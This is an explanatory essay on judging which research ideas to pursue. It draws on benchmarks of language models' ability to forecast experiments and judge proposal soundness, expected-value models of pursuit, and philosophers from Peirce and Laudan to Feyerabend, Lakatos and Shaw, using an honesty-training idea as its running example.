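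In 2025, Wen, Si and colleagues found that models without special training did no better than chance at picking the better of two research ideas. A version of GPT-4.1 that they trained on 6,000 earlier pairs picked correctly 77% of the time. More recent models can do better than chance without such training, at least on small problems. Bansal and colleagues asked five models to predict the effects of 269 changes to machine-learning systems, roughly half written to help and half to do harm. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and the weakest for 69%.

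Predicting the size of an effect was harder. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the actual changes, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line fit, and every model underestimated large effects. Its R² ranged from 0.39 on one task to 0.94 on another. Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so some of the error is noise in the experiments. All the tasks were small and very different from testing a training method meant to make a language model honest.

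Models can also overestimate effect sizes. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, found that GPT-4 predicted 469 effects from survey experiments about as accurately as pooled human forecasts, but overestimated how large the effects were. Because models can err in either direction, an assistant can't fix its size estimates with one general correction.

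*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models from around the end of 2025 could predict the outcomes of 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time and human experts about 20%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% at every level of confidence. Newer models may do better, but until someone shows that they do, a model's confident tone is a poor reason to raise an estimate of how likely an idea is to be right.

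Designing an experiment doesn't seem to help a model much in predicting its result. In Kanke's study, agents forecast whether their own experiments would pass and got a Brier score of 0.192, better than the 0.240 from simply using the pass rate on other papers. A fresh copy of the same model, given only the original paper and the written proposals, did about as well. Averaging the forecasts of six models gave 0.179, which matched the best single model without requiring anyone to identify it in advance. A researcher can easily get a second opinion this way, though models trained on the same literature will share some of its mistakes.

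Any such forecast should also have to beat a simple rule. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), for example, compares models' predictions of the next score in a series of experiments with two such rules, one predicting that the last score will repeat and the other that the best score so far will.

### Sound studies and true ideas

A study is sound if it could properly test its hypothesis whatever the result, and this is separate from whether the hypothesis is true. If the researcher compared the self-prediction model only with an untrained one, the study would be unsound even if the idea were right. Adding a model with the same amount of ordinary training would fix the study, but the idea would still have a 0.10 chance of being right. The better design would change how far the result should move that estimate.

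*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can judge soundness from a plan alone. It drew on 35,209 submissions from 2022 to 2026 to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference whose reviewers score a paper's soundness separately from its overall merit. Ho and colleagues kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and largely agreed, labelled those with high average soundness scores sound and those with low ones unsound, and dropped the rest. A language model then reconstructed each paper's original proposal, including the hypothesis and planned experiments but not the results, and each proposal was further checked against its paper. This left 1,099 proposals, 641 sound and 458 unsound.

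Ho and colleagues had 12 models judge every proposal under two prompts. In the standard prompt, they asked the model for a reasoned assessment. In the severe prompt, they told it to answer "low" unless the evidence of rigour was clear and compelling. They also had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results, with one researcher judging each proposal.

| Source of labels | Prompt | Unsound proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Gap (points) |
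|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR reviewers (1,099 proposals) | Standard | 74.0% | 91.8% | 17.8 |
| ICLR reviewers (1,099 proposals) | Severe | 19.9% | 36.2% | 16.3 |
| Experts who saw only the plan (327 proposals) | Standard | 64.8% | 91.1% | 26.3 |
| Experts who saw only the plan (327 proposals) | Severe | 15.0% | 32.5% | 17.5 |

Under the standard prompt, the average model approved nearly three-quarters of the unsound proposals. Under the severe prompt, it approved about a fifth of them, but only 36.2% of the sound ones. The gap between the two approval rates, which measures how well the models told sound from unsound, did not grow, so the severe prompt mostly made them reject more proposals of both kinds.

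The severe prompt affected individual models very differently. It improved Claude Opus 4.6, whose gap rose from about 25 points to 39. GPT-5.4 had a gap of 39 points under the standard prompt but rejected all 1,099 proposals under the severe one. So a researcher can't assume that a prompt which improves one model's judgment will improve another's.

A tendency to please authors doesn't fully explain the leniency. In the one model family that Ho and colleagues checked, a model without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, was just as lenient as the tuned version. The models also took the content of the plans into account. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and measures in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It could detect a glaring mismatch but missed many of the subtler flaws in real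 proposals.

The ICLR reviewers had read whole papers, so disappointing results may have lowered some of the soundness scores used as labels. The expert judgements avoid that problem and show the same pattern, but only one expert judged each proposal, so we can't use them to measure how well people do at the task. The standard prompt also described a "high" proposal as a strong scientific contribution, which is not quite the same as a sound test. The benchmark covers only machine learning, although that is close to most alignment experiments.

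### What a harsh prompt changes

How informative a model's verdict is depends on the prompt. Of all the proposals, 58% were sound. Under the standard prompt, 63% of the proposals that the average model approved were sound, so approval was very weak evidence of soundness. Rejection was more informative, because 69% of rejected proposals were unsound, compared with 42% overall. Under the severe prompt, approval became more informative, with 72% of approved proposals sound. But only 47% of rejected proposals were unsound, so rejection under that prompt was hardly a reason to drop a proposal.

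A researcher who asks an assistant to be brutal will therefore get more rejections but often no better judgement. It's more useful to ask about specific flaws. In one of Ho and colleagues' examples, a proposal claimed its method would be more efficient but listed no measure of efficiency. GPT-5.4 pointed out the omission and approved the plan anyway. The assistant should list such gaps, then say whether the study could still test its main claim despite each one. For the self-prediction idea, it would ask whether the plan can separate the effect of predicting one's own answers from the effect of extra training in general.

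Anyone who uses the same prompt regularly can test it on a few dozen old proposals of known quality and count how many of each kind the model approves. How strict the model should be depends on whether running a bad study would be worse than missing a good one. Neither consequence affects whether self-prediction training reduces lying, so the 0.10 probability should not change if the researcher asks for a harsher review.

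## Estimating what the work would be worth

Pursuing an idea with a 10% chance of being right might be an excellent use of the next few months or a waste of them. To find out which, the assistant has to estimate what the work would yield and how much time and other resources it would take. Some philosophers list signs that an idea is promising, and others treat research as an investment. The lists are useful for noticing an idea's advantages, but to weigh those advantages against each other or against the resources required, the assistant needs something like the investment approach.

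### Signs that an idea is promising

Fischer reports that Laudan illustrated his criterion, the rate at which a line of research solves problems, with John Dalton's atomic theory. Most chemists of Dalton's day explained reactions by supposing that each element combines more readily with some elements than with others, an approach that had produced results for a century. Dalton's theory had serious problems, but it predicted that substances combine in definite ratios, which gave chemists a long list of atomic weights to work out. A chemist could reasonably work on Dalton's theory without thinking it better supported than its rival.

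Laudan's rule fails for new ideas because they have no track record. Somebody has to work on an idea before it can solve problems, and the rule gives that person no reason to start. This is a serious gap, since Laudan wanted to explain how new theories get going. An assistant that applied the rule to the self-prediction idea would find that it had a problem-solving rate of zero, and would recommend whichever method had produced the most results lately.

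Even for older ideas, the rate depends on the period chosen. Particle physicists look very successful over the twentieth century but much less so after 2012, because they have found no new particles since discovering the Higgs boson that year. The rate also depends on how many people are working on the idea. Duerr and Fischer point out that general relativity stagnated between about 1925 and 1955, when it was outside the mainstream of physics, and then recovered spectacularly. Someone also has to count the problems and decide which ones matter, which is often what the researchers already disagree about.

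McMullin distinguished a theory's proven fertility, what it has achieved so far, from its untested fertility, its potential to solve outstanding problems and open up new areas. Only proven fertility bears on accepting a theory, while untested fertility is a reason to pursue it. But McMullin didn't explain how to recognise untested fertility in advance. Fischer also thinks he separated the two too sharply, since past success is often a reasonable guide to future success.

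In 1992 the philosopher Laurie Anne Whitt combined both approaches in a longer list of what she called indices of theory promise. Her historical indices concern what researchers have already done with a theory, such as refining its concepts or extending it to new problems without ad hoc repairs. Her formal indices are resources the theory offers for further research, chiefly analogies and experimental strategies. Even a new idea can have many of these resources.

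Ernest Rutherford's analogy between the hydrogen atom and the solar system was good by Whitt's standards. Physicists understood the solar system and had a well-established theory of it. They could match the nucleus precisely with the Sun and the electron with a planet, and the comparison left them many quantities to work out. Once researchers have worked out everything such an analogy suggests, it is no longer a reason for more research.

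Suppose the researcher expects self-prediction training to work because people find it harder to deceive when they have to say in advance what they will do. By Whitt's standards that analogy would be weak, unless psychologists had established the effect in people and the researcher could say what corresponds to it in a language model. The idea does much better on experimental strategy, because the researcher can train a small model this way and compare how much it lies with how much an ordinarily trained model lies.

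Fleisher calls such features promise reasons. They favour working on a theory because the work will promote successful inquiry, and they don't have to be evidence that the theory is true. One of Fleisher's examples is an anomaly, a fact that the theory has trouble explaining, which is even evidence against the theory. Astronomers who put the earth at the centre had trouble explaining why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, and some of them tried to solve the problem with methods borrowed from sun-centred astronomy. Their failure to solve it was valuable evidence against their theory.

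Lichtenstein proposed anomalies as a reason to pursue a theory, but only when the approach is otherwise promising. Without that condition, a theory would deserve more attention the worse it did. Blandfort and Pawar's finding is a kind of anomaly for the self-prediction idea, because it counts against the idea but also gives the researcher a specific question to answer, namely whether training can create the missing self-knowledge.

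How much each sign should count depends on circumstances. King (2025), in *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models*, describes how particle physicists changed their priorities after 2012. They had long favoured simple and general theories, but those theories led to no discoveries, and a much more powerful collider may not run until the 2070s. King argues that physicists are now right to work on complicated, narrow "ugly" models if existing machines can test them or if the models are radically new.

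Jamie Shaw, another philosopher, doubts that anyone can pick out promising research when it has no practical deadline. He thinks we can treat all such proposals as equally likely to succeed, and that choosing between them is a matter of taste. He cites studies comparing reviewers' scores with later success, which he thinks show that reviewers have some ability to predict success within about five years but not beyond. Fischer replies that foundational research has deadlines of its own, because a field that waits too long between experiments has nothing to train its young researchers on. But Fischer agrees that success is easier to predict when the research answers a well-defined need. An assistant therefore has more evidence to use when judging a short test of the self-prediction idea than when judging whether self-knowledge will matter to alignment in twenty years.

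### Why a test that refutes the idea can still be worth running

Most testable theories are false, as Fleisher notes, so being testable hardly makes a theory more likely to be right. Testability is still a strong reason to work on a theory, because a test produces new evidence whatever the result. Much of the expected benefit comes from cases where the test shows that the theory is false.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that someone who wants true beliefs should normally pursue the better-supported theory, because work on a probably false theory is likely to "breed more falsehood". Nyrup (2017), in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, replies that a false theory will usually fail a reliable test, and researchers then learn a truth, namely that the theory is false. Kitcher's worry applies better to people who rely on a doubtful theory to solve other problems.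 For example, a company that used self-prediction training in its products before anyone had tested it would take that risk, but a researcher who tests it on a small model would not.

A failed test isn't always informative, though. Suppose the model lies as much after the training as before. That result is evidence that this kind of self-knowledge doesn't make models honest, but only if the model has learned to predict its own answers accurately. Otherwise, the researcher has hardly tested the idea. The researcher should therefore measure the accuracy of the predictions as well as the amount of lying, which takes little extra work and makes a failure much easier to interpret.

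### Research as an investment

The investment approach goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who called it the economy of research. Peirce observed that hypotheses arrive in "an overwhelming flood", while checking each one is "so very costly in time, energy, and money". On this view, researchers should therefore choose the hypotheses that promise the best return on their effort, considering both how plausible a hypothesis is and the resources needed to test it. Peirce thought that researchers should examine even an improbable hypothesis early if they can test and reject it quickly. He also compared the choice with the game of twenty questions, in which a good question narrows the possibilities whatever the answer.

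Nyrup takes an example of cheap research from the historian and philosopher of physics Allan Franklin. In the 1980s physicists tested the hypothesis of a "fifth force", about 1% as strong as gravity and with a range of roughly 100 metres. By the end of 1990 they regarded it as refuted, but some continued the experiments. They didn't expect to find the force, but the equipment was already in place, and further measurements could improve their techniques and show how large other departures from Newton's law of gravity could still be.

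Nyrup turns Peirce's idea into a family of decision models. In the simplest, a hypothesis is either true or false, and researchers who work on it end up accepting it, rejecting it or remaining undecided, which gives six possible outcomes. Each outcome has a value, which depends on how much the researchers would learn, and a probability, which depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true and how reliable the tests are. The expected value of the work is the sum of the six values, each multiplied by its probability. For researchers who start out undecided, accepting a truth or rejecting a falsehood is a gain, while accepting a falsehood or rejecting a truth is a loss.

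### The self-prediction idea in numbers

A cut-down version of Nyrup's model, with the cost subtracted, is enough for the example:

value = p·d·R + (1 − p)·W − C

- p is the chance that the idea is right.
- d is the chance that the study detects this, if the idea is right.
- R is the value of a detected success.
- W is the value of learning that the idea is wrong.
- C is the cost of the study.

R, W and C must be in the same unit, such as the value of a week of the researcher's time. Since p is the chance that the whole idea is right, the study has to go on to test a much stronger model if the small-model test succeeds. C is the average cost of the whole study. The formula assumes that the study always exposes a false idea.

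The assistant has already put p at 0.10. Let d be 0.8, R 100, W 5 and C 6, all of them invented like the estimate of p:

value = 0.10 × 0.8 × 100 + 0.90 × 5 − 6 = 8 + 4.5 − 6 = 6.5

Now take a likelier rival, such as the idea that adding more examples to ordinary honesty training will reduce lying slightly further. Suppose it has a 0.6 chance of being right. R is only 10, because the improvement would be small, and W is only 1, because a failure would teach the researcher little. With the same d and C:

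value = 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 − 6 = 4.8 + 0.4 − 6 = −0.8

The rival idea is six times as likely to be right but still isn't worth pursuing. The researcher may disagree with any of these numbers, so the assistant should check how much the result depends on them. In every row below, d is 0.8 and C is 6.

| Case | p | R | W | Expected gain from success | Expected gain from failure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
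| Self-prediction idea | 0.10 | 100 | 5 | 8.0 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Likelier rival | 0.60 | 10 | 1 | 4.8 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Self-prediction, less likely | 0.02 | 100 | 5 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| Self-prediction, failure teaches nothing | 0.10 | 100 | 0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Self-prediction, both changes | 0.02 | 100 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | −4.4 |

A sceptic who puts p at 0.02 can still agree that the study is just worth running, because learning that the idea is wrong would be worth nearly as much as the work the study takes. If p is 0.10, the study is worth running even if a failure would teach nothing. But if p is 0.02 and a failure would teach nothing, the researcher should drop the idea. The likelihood that an idea is true therefore affects whether it is worth pursuing, but does not settle the question by itself.

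How precisely the assistant needs to know p depends on W. If W is 5, the study is worth running whenever p is above about 0.013, and every value the assistant could defend, from 0.04 to 0.24, is above that. If W is 0, p has to be above 0.075, which falls inside that range, so the assistant can't decide whether to run the study without a better estimate of p. Keeping W at 5 as p falls is also rather generous, because someone who is already 98% sure that an idea is wrong gains less from having that confirmed.

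In the formula, a lower p makes a study more worthwhile whenever W is greater than d × R. Nyrup's main example is a hypothesis that researchers already accept, where new doubts give them a reason to check whether they have been relying on a mistake. Suppose a company already uses a method for making its models honest, and confirming again that it works is worth 2, while discovering that it doesn't is worth 40. With the same d and C, the check has a value of about −0.6 if the method has a 90% chance of working and 3.3 if the chance is 80%.

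Misleading results can also lower a study's value. Suppose a false idea passes the test one time in twenty, and acting on the mistake would do 50 units of harm. The value of the self-prediction study would then fall from 6.5 to about 4.0. For a method that companies might use to make their models trustworthy, a false success could easily do more than 50 units of harm.

Putting knowledge and cost in the same unit is perhaps the most questionable step, and Nyrup doubts it is always possible. Dividing the expected gain by the cost is an alternative, but it makes a project that is expected to leave researchers worse informed look better the more it costs. For example, an expected loss of 2 gives a ratio of −2 at a cost of 1, but only −0.5 at a cost of 4. Nyrup suggests it may be better to treat the budget as a fixed limit and look for the set of projects within it that has the highest expected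 gain. This also allows for two results that are worth more together than separately.

Researchers also can't always foresee what they will find. Fischer gives the example of X-rays, which Wilhelm Röntgen couldn't have included in any estimate of what his experiments were worth. The value of a result can also change after the experiment. In 1965, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson couldn't get rid of the background noise in their radio antenna. It looked like a nuisance, possibly caused by pigeons, but turned out to be radiation of great importance to cosmology.

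### Experiments that pay off either way

Fischer calls an experiment a no-lose situation when every foreseeable result would be a significant advance. The search for the Higgs boson is the standard example. Before its discovery, physicists argued that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN had to find either the Higgs boson or something else new. Otherwise their theory would violate unitarity, a core principle of quantum mechanics that requires the probabilities of all possible outcomes to add up to one. They could therefore defend the cost of the search without being sure the Higgs boson existed.

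Physicists also argued that the collider would find other new particles, because without them the mass of the Higgs boson seemed to require an implausibly exact balance between quantities in the theory. No such particles have appeared, and King reports that physicists now regard this argument with suspicion. An argument that an experiment is bound to find something is reliable only if the theory behind it is.

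Alignment researchers have no theory as well established as quantum mechanics from which to derive such an assurance, but they can design studies so that each likely result is useful. In the formula, studying a false idea has a net benefit if W is greater than C. The self-prediction study doesn't quite meet this condition, with W at 5 and C at 6. If measuring the accuracy of the model's predictions raised W to 7 without raising C, the study would have a net benefit even if the idea were wrong. The researcher could still have a net loss of C if the idea were right and the study missed it.

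### Ranking instead of calculating

King objects that decision models like Nyrup's leave out what people most want to know, which is how to arrive at the numbers. King says such a model has no separate terms for an idea's novelty or ease of testing, so researchers have to include both in the idea's estimated value. That seems fair about novelty but less so about ease of testing, which affects both d and C in the self-prediction example. Nyrup doesn't claim that scientists should try to calculate expected values in practice, and warns that the mathematics can make rough estimates look precise. The models are meant to clarify how the considerations fit together.

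Duerr and Fischer keep Peirce's comparison of costs and benefits but replace the calculation with a reasoned ranking. In their virtue-economic account, the benefits of pursuing an idea are the theoretical virtues it could plausibly have once developed, such as accuracy, explanatory power and the ability to connect separate phenomena. The costs are the mental effort the work would take. This effort is lower for ideas that are simple, fit with existing knowledge or have a useful analogy.

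The person judging an idea decides how much each virtue matters, then checks those weights against theories widely regarded as great successes. If the weights would have led them to dismiss general relativity, for example, they have a reason to change the weights. They also compare the weights and their verdicts on past theories with their general views about science, and adjust all three until they fit together. Two competent people can do this carefully and still rank the same ideas differently, and Duerr and Fischer consider such disagreement reasonable.

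King finds this approach more fruitful than a formal model. It also suits an assistant, which can give reasons for a ranking more honestly than it can defend R = 100. But Duerr and Fischer describe an ideal scientist with purely intellectual aims, whose work takes only mental effort. The researcher with the self-prediction idea also has a compute budget and a practical goal. Alignment is also too young to have many agreed successes to check the weights against.

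The assistant can combine the two approaches by using rough numbers to find which disagreements matter, then stating its conclusion as a ranking. It might say, "I'd put the self-prediction study ahead of more honesty training, because a success would matter much more and you would still learn something from a failure. I'd change my mind if you had no way to check whether the model had learned to predict itself."

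### When the imagined payoff is enormous

One objection to multiplying a probability by a payoff is that a large enough payoff will justify any idea. Suppose the self-prediction idea had a one in ten thousand chance of being right, but the researcher valued success at 100,000 because it might prevent a catastrophe. The expected gain from success would be 0.0001 × 0.8 × 100,000 = 8, the same as before. Alignment research is especially prone to this problem because people in the field often think the stakes are extremely high.

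A larger payoff usually depends on more things going right. For self-prediction training to prevent a catastrophe, companies would have to adopt it, it would have to keep working in their models, and no other method could have done the job as well. If success would be worth 1,000 when all these conditions hold, and there is a 5% chance that they do, that payoff adds only 50 to R. A researcher who raises R without including these probabilities overestimates it, because they count the full payoff but only the uncertainty of the first step.

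The benefit is also rarely unique to one idea. If preventing a catastrophe justifies work on self-prediction, it also justifies work on many other ways to make models honest. Nyrup stresses that deciding what to pursue ultimately means comparing ideas, so a benefit they all share does little to favour any one of them. The choice then depends on which idea is more likely to work, easier to test and cheaper.

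Duerr and Fischer's requirements for keeping rankings from being arbitrary also help here. The judge should be well informed and impartial, which the person who had the idea often isn't. The judge's weights also have to give sensible answers in other cases. Someone who values the success of self-prediction at 100,000 should be willing to use the same figure for a comparable idea they dislike.

Fleisher suggests a further limit on when researchers should challenge a consensus. Their theory has to be a live option, meaning that it has some evidence in its favour or that they have found a flaw in the evidence against it. Marshall and Warren met this condition because they had seen bacteria in stomach samples and Palmer hadn't used the right stain, while people who believe the earth is flat don't meet it. Applied more widely, the condition would rule out some ideas before anyone calculates a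 payoff.

The assistant can avoid much of the argument by calculating how large R would have to be to justify the study. With p at 0.10 and the other numbers unchanged, the self-prediction study is worth running if R is at least about 19. With p at 0.02 and nothing to learn from failure, R would have to be 375. The researcher can then ask whether a success could plausibly be worth that much, which is easier than estimating R from scratch. A tiny chance of an enormous benefit may still sometimes be worth taking, but these replies make it much harder to reach that conclusion just by imagining a bigger benefit.

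### Whether promise reasons are epistemic or practical

Philosophers disagree about what kind of reason a promise reason is. Epistemic reasons concern knowledge and truth, and the usual view is that only evidence can be an epistemic reason. If so, ease of testing is a practical reason to work on an idea, just as good pay is. Some pragmatists go further and deny that epistemic reasons are a separate category.

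Fleisher argues that promise reasons are epistemic even though they aren't evidence. He groups them with reasons that depend on what other researchers are doing, and calls them all inquisitive reasons. An inquisitive reason favours an action because it is likely to promote successful inquiry in the right way. Like evidence, these reasons serve the aims of inquiry, and they also seem to apply to people who don't share those aims. Fleisher imagines an archaeologist who picks an overcrowded project because the weather at the site is pleasant, although he could contribute far more to a neglected one. We can still criticise the archaeologist as an inquirer, even though he doesn't care about the truth.

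The words "in the right way" address an awkward example. Sammy, a scientist, is slightly more productive on days when she has a good sandwich, and one of the two labs she could join is near her favourite sandwich shop. Joining that lab would promote successful inquiry, but the sandwiches hardly seem an epistemic reason to prefer its theory. Fleisher argues that people can't weigh every tiny consideration sensibly, so the standards of inquiry exclude whole classes of them.

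Fischer points out that if sandwiches are left out of judgments about how promising research is only because their effect is small, then a large enough effect would count. Decent food on a research campus, for example, might make everyone there much more productive. Fischer accepts this but distinguishes the promise of a theory from the promise of the whole research situation. Closing the canteen would make the lab a worse place to work, but it wouldn't make the lab's theory less promising.

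Šešelja and Straßer tried to connect promise more directly with the usual standards for believing a theory. In Fischer's account of their view, whether to accept a theory depends on how coherent it is now, and whether to pursue it depends on how coherent it could become. Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift was promising in this sense because a single claim could explain both the matching coastlines of different continents and the similar fossils found on them. But Šešelja and Straßer also require a theory to come with a programme for solving its problems, and Fischer notes that this requirement has no counterpart in their standard for belief. Nyrup adds that they overlook research meant to show that a theory is false.

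Nyrup classes decisions about pursuit as practical, because they concern what to do rather than what the world is like. But in the models, Nyrup measures success by what researchers learn, so the disagreement with Fleisher is narrower than the labels suggest. The disagreement matters mainly when a researcher doesn't share the aims of inquiry. If Fleisher is right, the assistant can tell a researcher who wants a quick publication that another project would be better research, and the criticism applies whatever the researcher wants. If reasons for pursuit are purely practical, the assistant can only point out that the other project would serve different goals.

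## Deciding when to keep working on an idea the evidence is against

Suppose the researcher runs the self-prediction study and the trained model lies as much as before. The researcher wants to try again with more training. Stopping now might lose a good idea because of one bad test. But a researcher who never lets a test count against an idea can spend years on one that is wrong.

### The case for holding on

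In his 1970 essay *Consolations for the Specialist*, Feyerabend defends a "principle of tenacity", under which scientists should choose the theory that promises the most fruitful results and stick to it even if it runs into considerable difficulties. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had proposed keeping a theory until it became inconsistent with the data, but Feyerabend wanted scientists to be free to keep it even then.

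His first reason was that theories can improve, and may later explain facts that once seemed to refute them. He also thought scientists shouldn't trust experimental results too much. For example, Dayton Miller's repetition of a famous experiment on the speed of light seemed to count against Einstein's theory of relativity, and physicists needed about twenty-five years to find out what had disturbed the measurements.

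Feyerabend's most important point is that a test always relies on other theories besides the one being tested. To test Copernicus's claim that the earth moves, astronomers needed theories of the atmosphere, of moving bodies, and of how people see through a telescope. Nobody could expect all of these theories to be ready as soon as Copernicus had his idea. A test of the self-prediction idea similarly relies on a method for finding out what a model knows. If that method is poor, the test could miss a real drop in lying.

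Peirce had used the word "tenacity" differently in 1877. In his "method of tenacity", a person settles what to believe by clinging to an opinion, dwelling on whatever supports it and avoiding anything that might disturb it. Peirce thought this breaks down once the person notices that other people think differently. Feyerabend's principle is about what to work on, and people can follow it while paying full attention to the evidence against the idea. A researcher who tells the assistant "the idea looks less likely now, but I want to try one more version" is tenacious only in Feyerabend's sense. A researcher who refuses to consider the idea any less likely is closer to what Peirce described.

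Tenacity alone would let scientists keep every theory forever, so Feyerabend combined it with a principle of proliferation, under which they should develop rival theories even when the accepted one seems to have no faults. Rivals can turn a harmless oddity into a serious problem. For example, physicists could not use Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, to refute the established theory of heat until they had a rival theory in which heat is the motion of molecules. Once a rival makes a theory's difficulties clearer and offers a promising way to solve them, the principle of tenacity itself favours switching, because the rival is now more promising.

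Thomas Kuhn, the historian who popularised the word "paradigm" for the framework that scientists in a field share, made a stronger case for commitment. He argued that nature is "vastly too complex to be explored even approximately at random", so scientists need a framework for deciding what is relevant. As Feyerabend reports the argument, scientists should also keep to a single framework, because they will find where it fails only by trying relentlessly to make nature fit it. If they fail repeatedly, their reason to look for something new comes from nature rather than from their own preferences.

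Feyerabend agreed with Kuhn that scientists should persist with an idea, but not that they should keep to one framework. He pointed out that Kuhn himself thought scientists need alternatives to refute a theory. In the nineteenth century, physicists worked with three incompatible frameworks, for mechanics, heat and electromagnetism, and the conflicts between them led to relativity and quantum theory. This is a good argument against a whole field committing itself to one idea. It is compatible with Kuhn's point that somebody has to give an idea a long and serious trial, and a single quick study of self-prediction may not be enough of one.

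### Progress as a condition for persisting

The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to distinguish reasonable persistence from stubbornness. In *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, he judges a series of theories instead of a single one. The theories in a research programme share a hard core of central claims, which scientists protect by adjusting a "protective belt" of other assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives the example of a planet that strays from the orbit Newton's theory predicts. A Newtonian would keep the laws of motion and gravity and look for another body pulling the planet off course.

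A programme is progressive if its new versions predict unexpected facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if they predict nothing new or their new predictions keep failing. Lakatos's favourite example of progress was Edmond Halley using Newton's theory to predict, some seventy years ahead, when and where a comet would return. His example of degeneration was Marxism, because in his view Marxists made bold predictions that failed and then explained each failure afterwards.

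The hard core of the self-prediction idea might be that a model with more self-knowledge will be more honest. Assumptions about the amount of training and the kind of questions would belong to the protective belt. After the failed study, the researcher might suggest that the training works only on topics where the model has learned to predict itself well. That suggestion would be progressive if it led to a new prediction and a further experiment confirmed it. For example, it might predict that lying falls most on the topics where self-prediction is most accurate.

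Progress in this sense is a much stronger reason to keep working on a theory than to believe it. Lakatos admitted that with enough ingenuity and some luck, scientists can keep even a false theory progressing for a long time. He also thought scientists could reasonably work on two rival programmes at once. Newton, for instance, developed Descartes's theory that whirlpools of matter carry the planets around, to show that it conflicted with the known laws of planetary motion.

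### "Why not wait a little longer?"

Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's standard never requires scientists to abandon a programme, because one that is degenerating today may be about to begin a long period of progress. The standard therefore has no practical force without a time limit. But any time limit is open to the argument Lakatos had used against people who reject theories too quickly. If scientists may wait ten years for a programme to recover, why not eleven? Feyerabend concluded that the standard was a "verbal ornament".

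Lakatos replied that the objection confuses judging a programme with advising scientists what to do. "It is perfectly rational to play a risky game", he wrote, as long as scientists don't deceive themselves about the risk. They may stick with a degenerating programme even after a rival has overtaken it, but they must not deny its poor record, and somebody should publicly record how each programme is doing. He also thought that journals should usually refuse papers from people who persist with such a programme, and that research foundations should refuse them money.

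These last recommendations weaken the reply, because telling a foundation to refuse funding to a programme is advice. They also affect some programmes much more than others, since a philosopher can keep working without funding but someone who needs to train large models can't. If journals and foundations followed Lakatos strictly, they would end some programmes that would have recovered, but if they ignored him, his standard would have no effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the second possibility to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them, and describes the dilemma as still unsolved.

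Feyerabend developed the attack in his 1975 book *Against Method*, which is famous for the slogan "anything goes". He objected to rules that are supposed to hold in every situation. People often take the slogan as permission to work on whatever they like, but in a later edition he denied that it was a principle he held and described it as the terrified exclamation of a rationalist who looks closely at history.

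That leaves room for rules that hold in one situation. A researcher deciding how to spend the next six weeks doesn't need to know when self-knowledge is finished as an approach to honesty, which may be impossible to say. Continuing takes time the researcher could spend on something else, and each failure in a sound test makes success less likely. The researcher can stop for those reasons and still admit that the idea might recover.

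### Whether any criteria can guide the choice

*What Should We Do in Science?*, from the University of Turku, describes how Jamie Shaw has used Feyerabend's ideas to challenge all general criteria for deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing, including whether to take it up in the first place. Philosophers have proposed at least seven such criteria, and Shaw argues that applying any of them means judging an idea by what scientists currently know. Some of the most valuable research, such as Galileo's, fitted so badly with the knowledge of its time that it would not have met these criteria.

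Shaw's deeper argument is that research can change the standards used to judge it. The right standards would then be the ones that exist after the research, so nobody could know whether an idea was worth pursuing until somebody had pursued it. In the self-prediction case, the researcher might discover that the usual tests for lying mostly detect confusion. The study's negative result would then be weak evidence about lying, and a decision to stop because of it would have relied on a faulty test.

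The University of Turku essay replies that this argument depends on science changing radically, which may not happen, and that people can make good decisions about research without predicting the result. For example, nobody knows whether fusion power will be commercially useful, but there can be good reasons to expect the current experiments to answer that question. The researcher can likewise ask whether a repeat study would settle something the first study left open.

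Shaw does allow criteria in some contexts, mainly for work that is short-term or has a practical deadline. In *Revisiting the Basic/Applied Science Distinction*, Shaw (2022) calls research with such a deadline "urgent science". In *A Pluralism Worth Having*, Shaw (2018) also accepts limits on tenacity and proliferation, drawn partly from Peirce's economy of research. In *Duhem on Good Sense and Theory Pursuit*, Shaw (2021) argues that what the physicist Pierre Duhem called "good sense" includes criteria for abandoning a theory.

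A six-week study with a definite question is well within the range where Shaw thinks prediction is possible. His challenge is much more serious for the question of whether alignment researchers should give up on self-knowledge altogether, and an assistant should be far less confident in answering it.

### Counting the outsiders who were wrong

Specialists dismissed continental drift and the bacterial theory of ulcers, and both turned out to be right. People who want to continue after a failure often cite famous cases like these, but such cases are a selected sample, because most people who persisted with a rejected idea and were wrong have been forgotten.

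The stories show that many successful ideas met resistance, but a researcher deciding whether to persist needs to know what share of resisted ideas succeed. That share can be small even if most successful ideas met resistance. Suppose 1,000 ideas fail a sound first test, and 10 of them are nevertheless right. If researchers persisted with all 1,000, the 10 successes could supply plenty of stories about persistence, but the success rate would be only 1%. These numbers are invented, and the rate in a real field might be much higher or lower.

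The record is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out correct ideas that researchers dropped too early and nobody returned to. So counting famous outsiders doesn't show how often persistence succeeds or how often giving up is a mistake.

Philosophers' own use of history has a similar weakness. Schindler, in *Beyond footnotes*, finds in Lakatos the idea that a good theory of scientific method should make as much of the history of science as possible come out as rational. When people test rules of method mainly on great achievements, they learn whether a rule would have stopped someone like Newton or Galileo. Even a rule telling everybody to carry on forever would pass that test, because it doesn't measure how many hopeless projects a rule would have allowed to continue.

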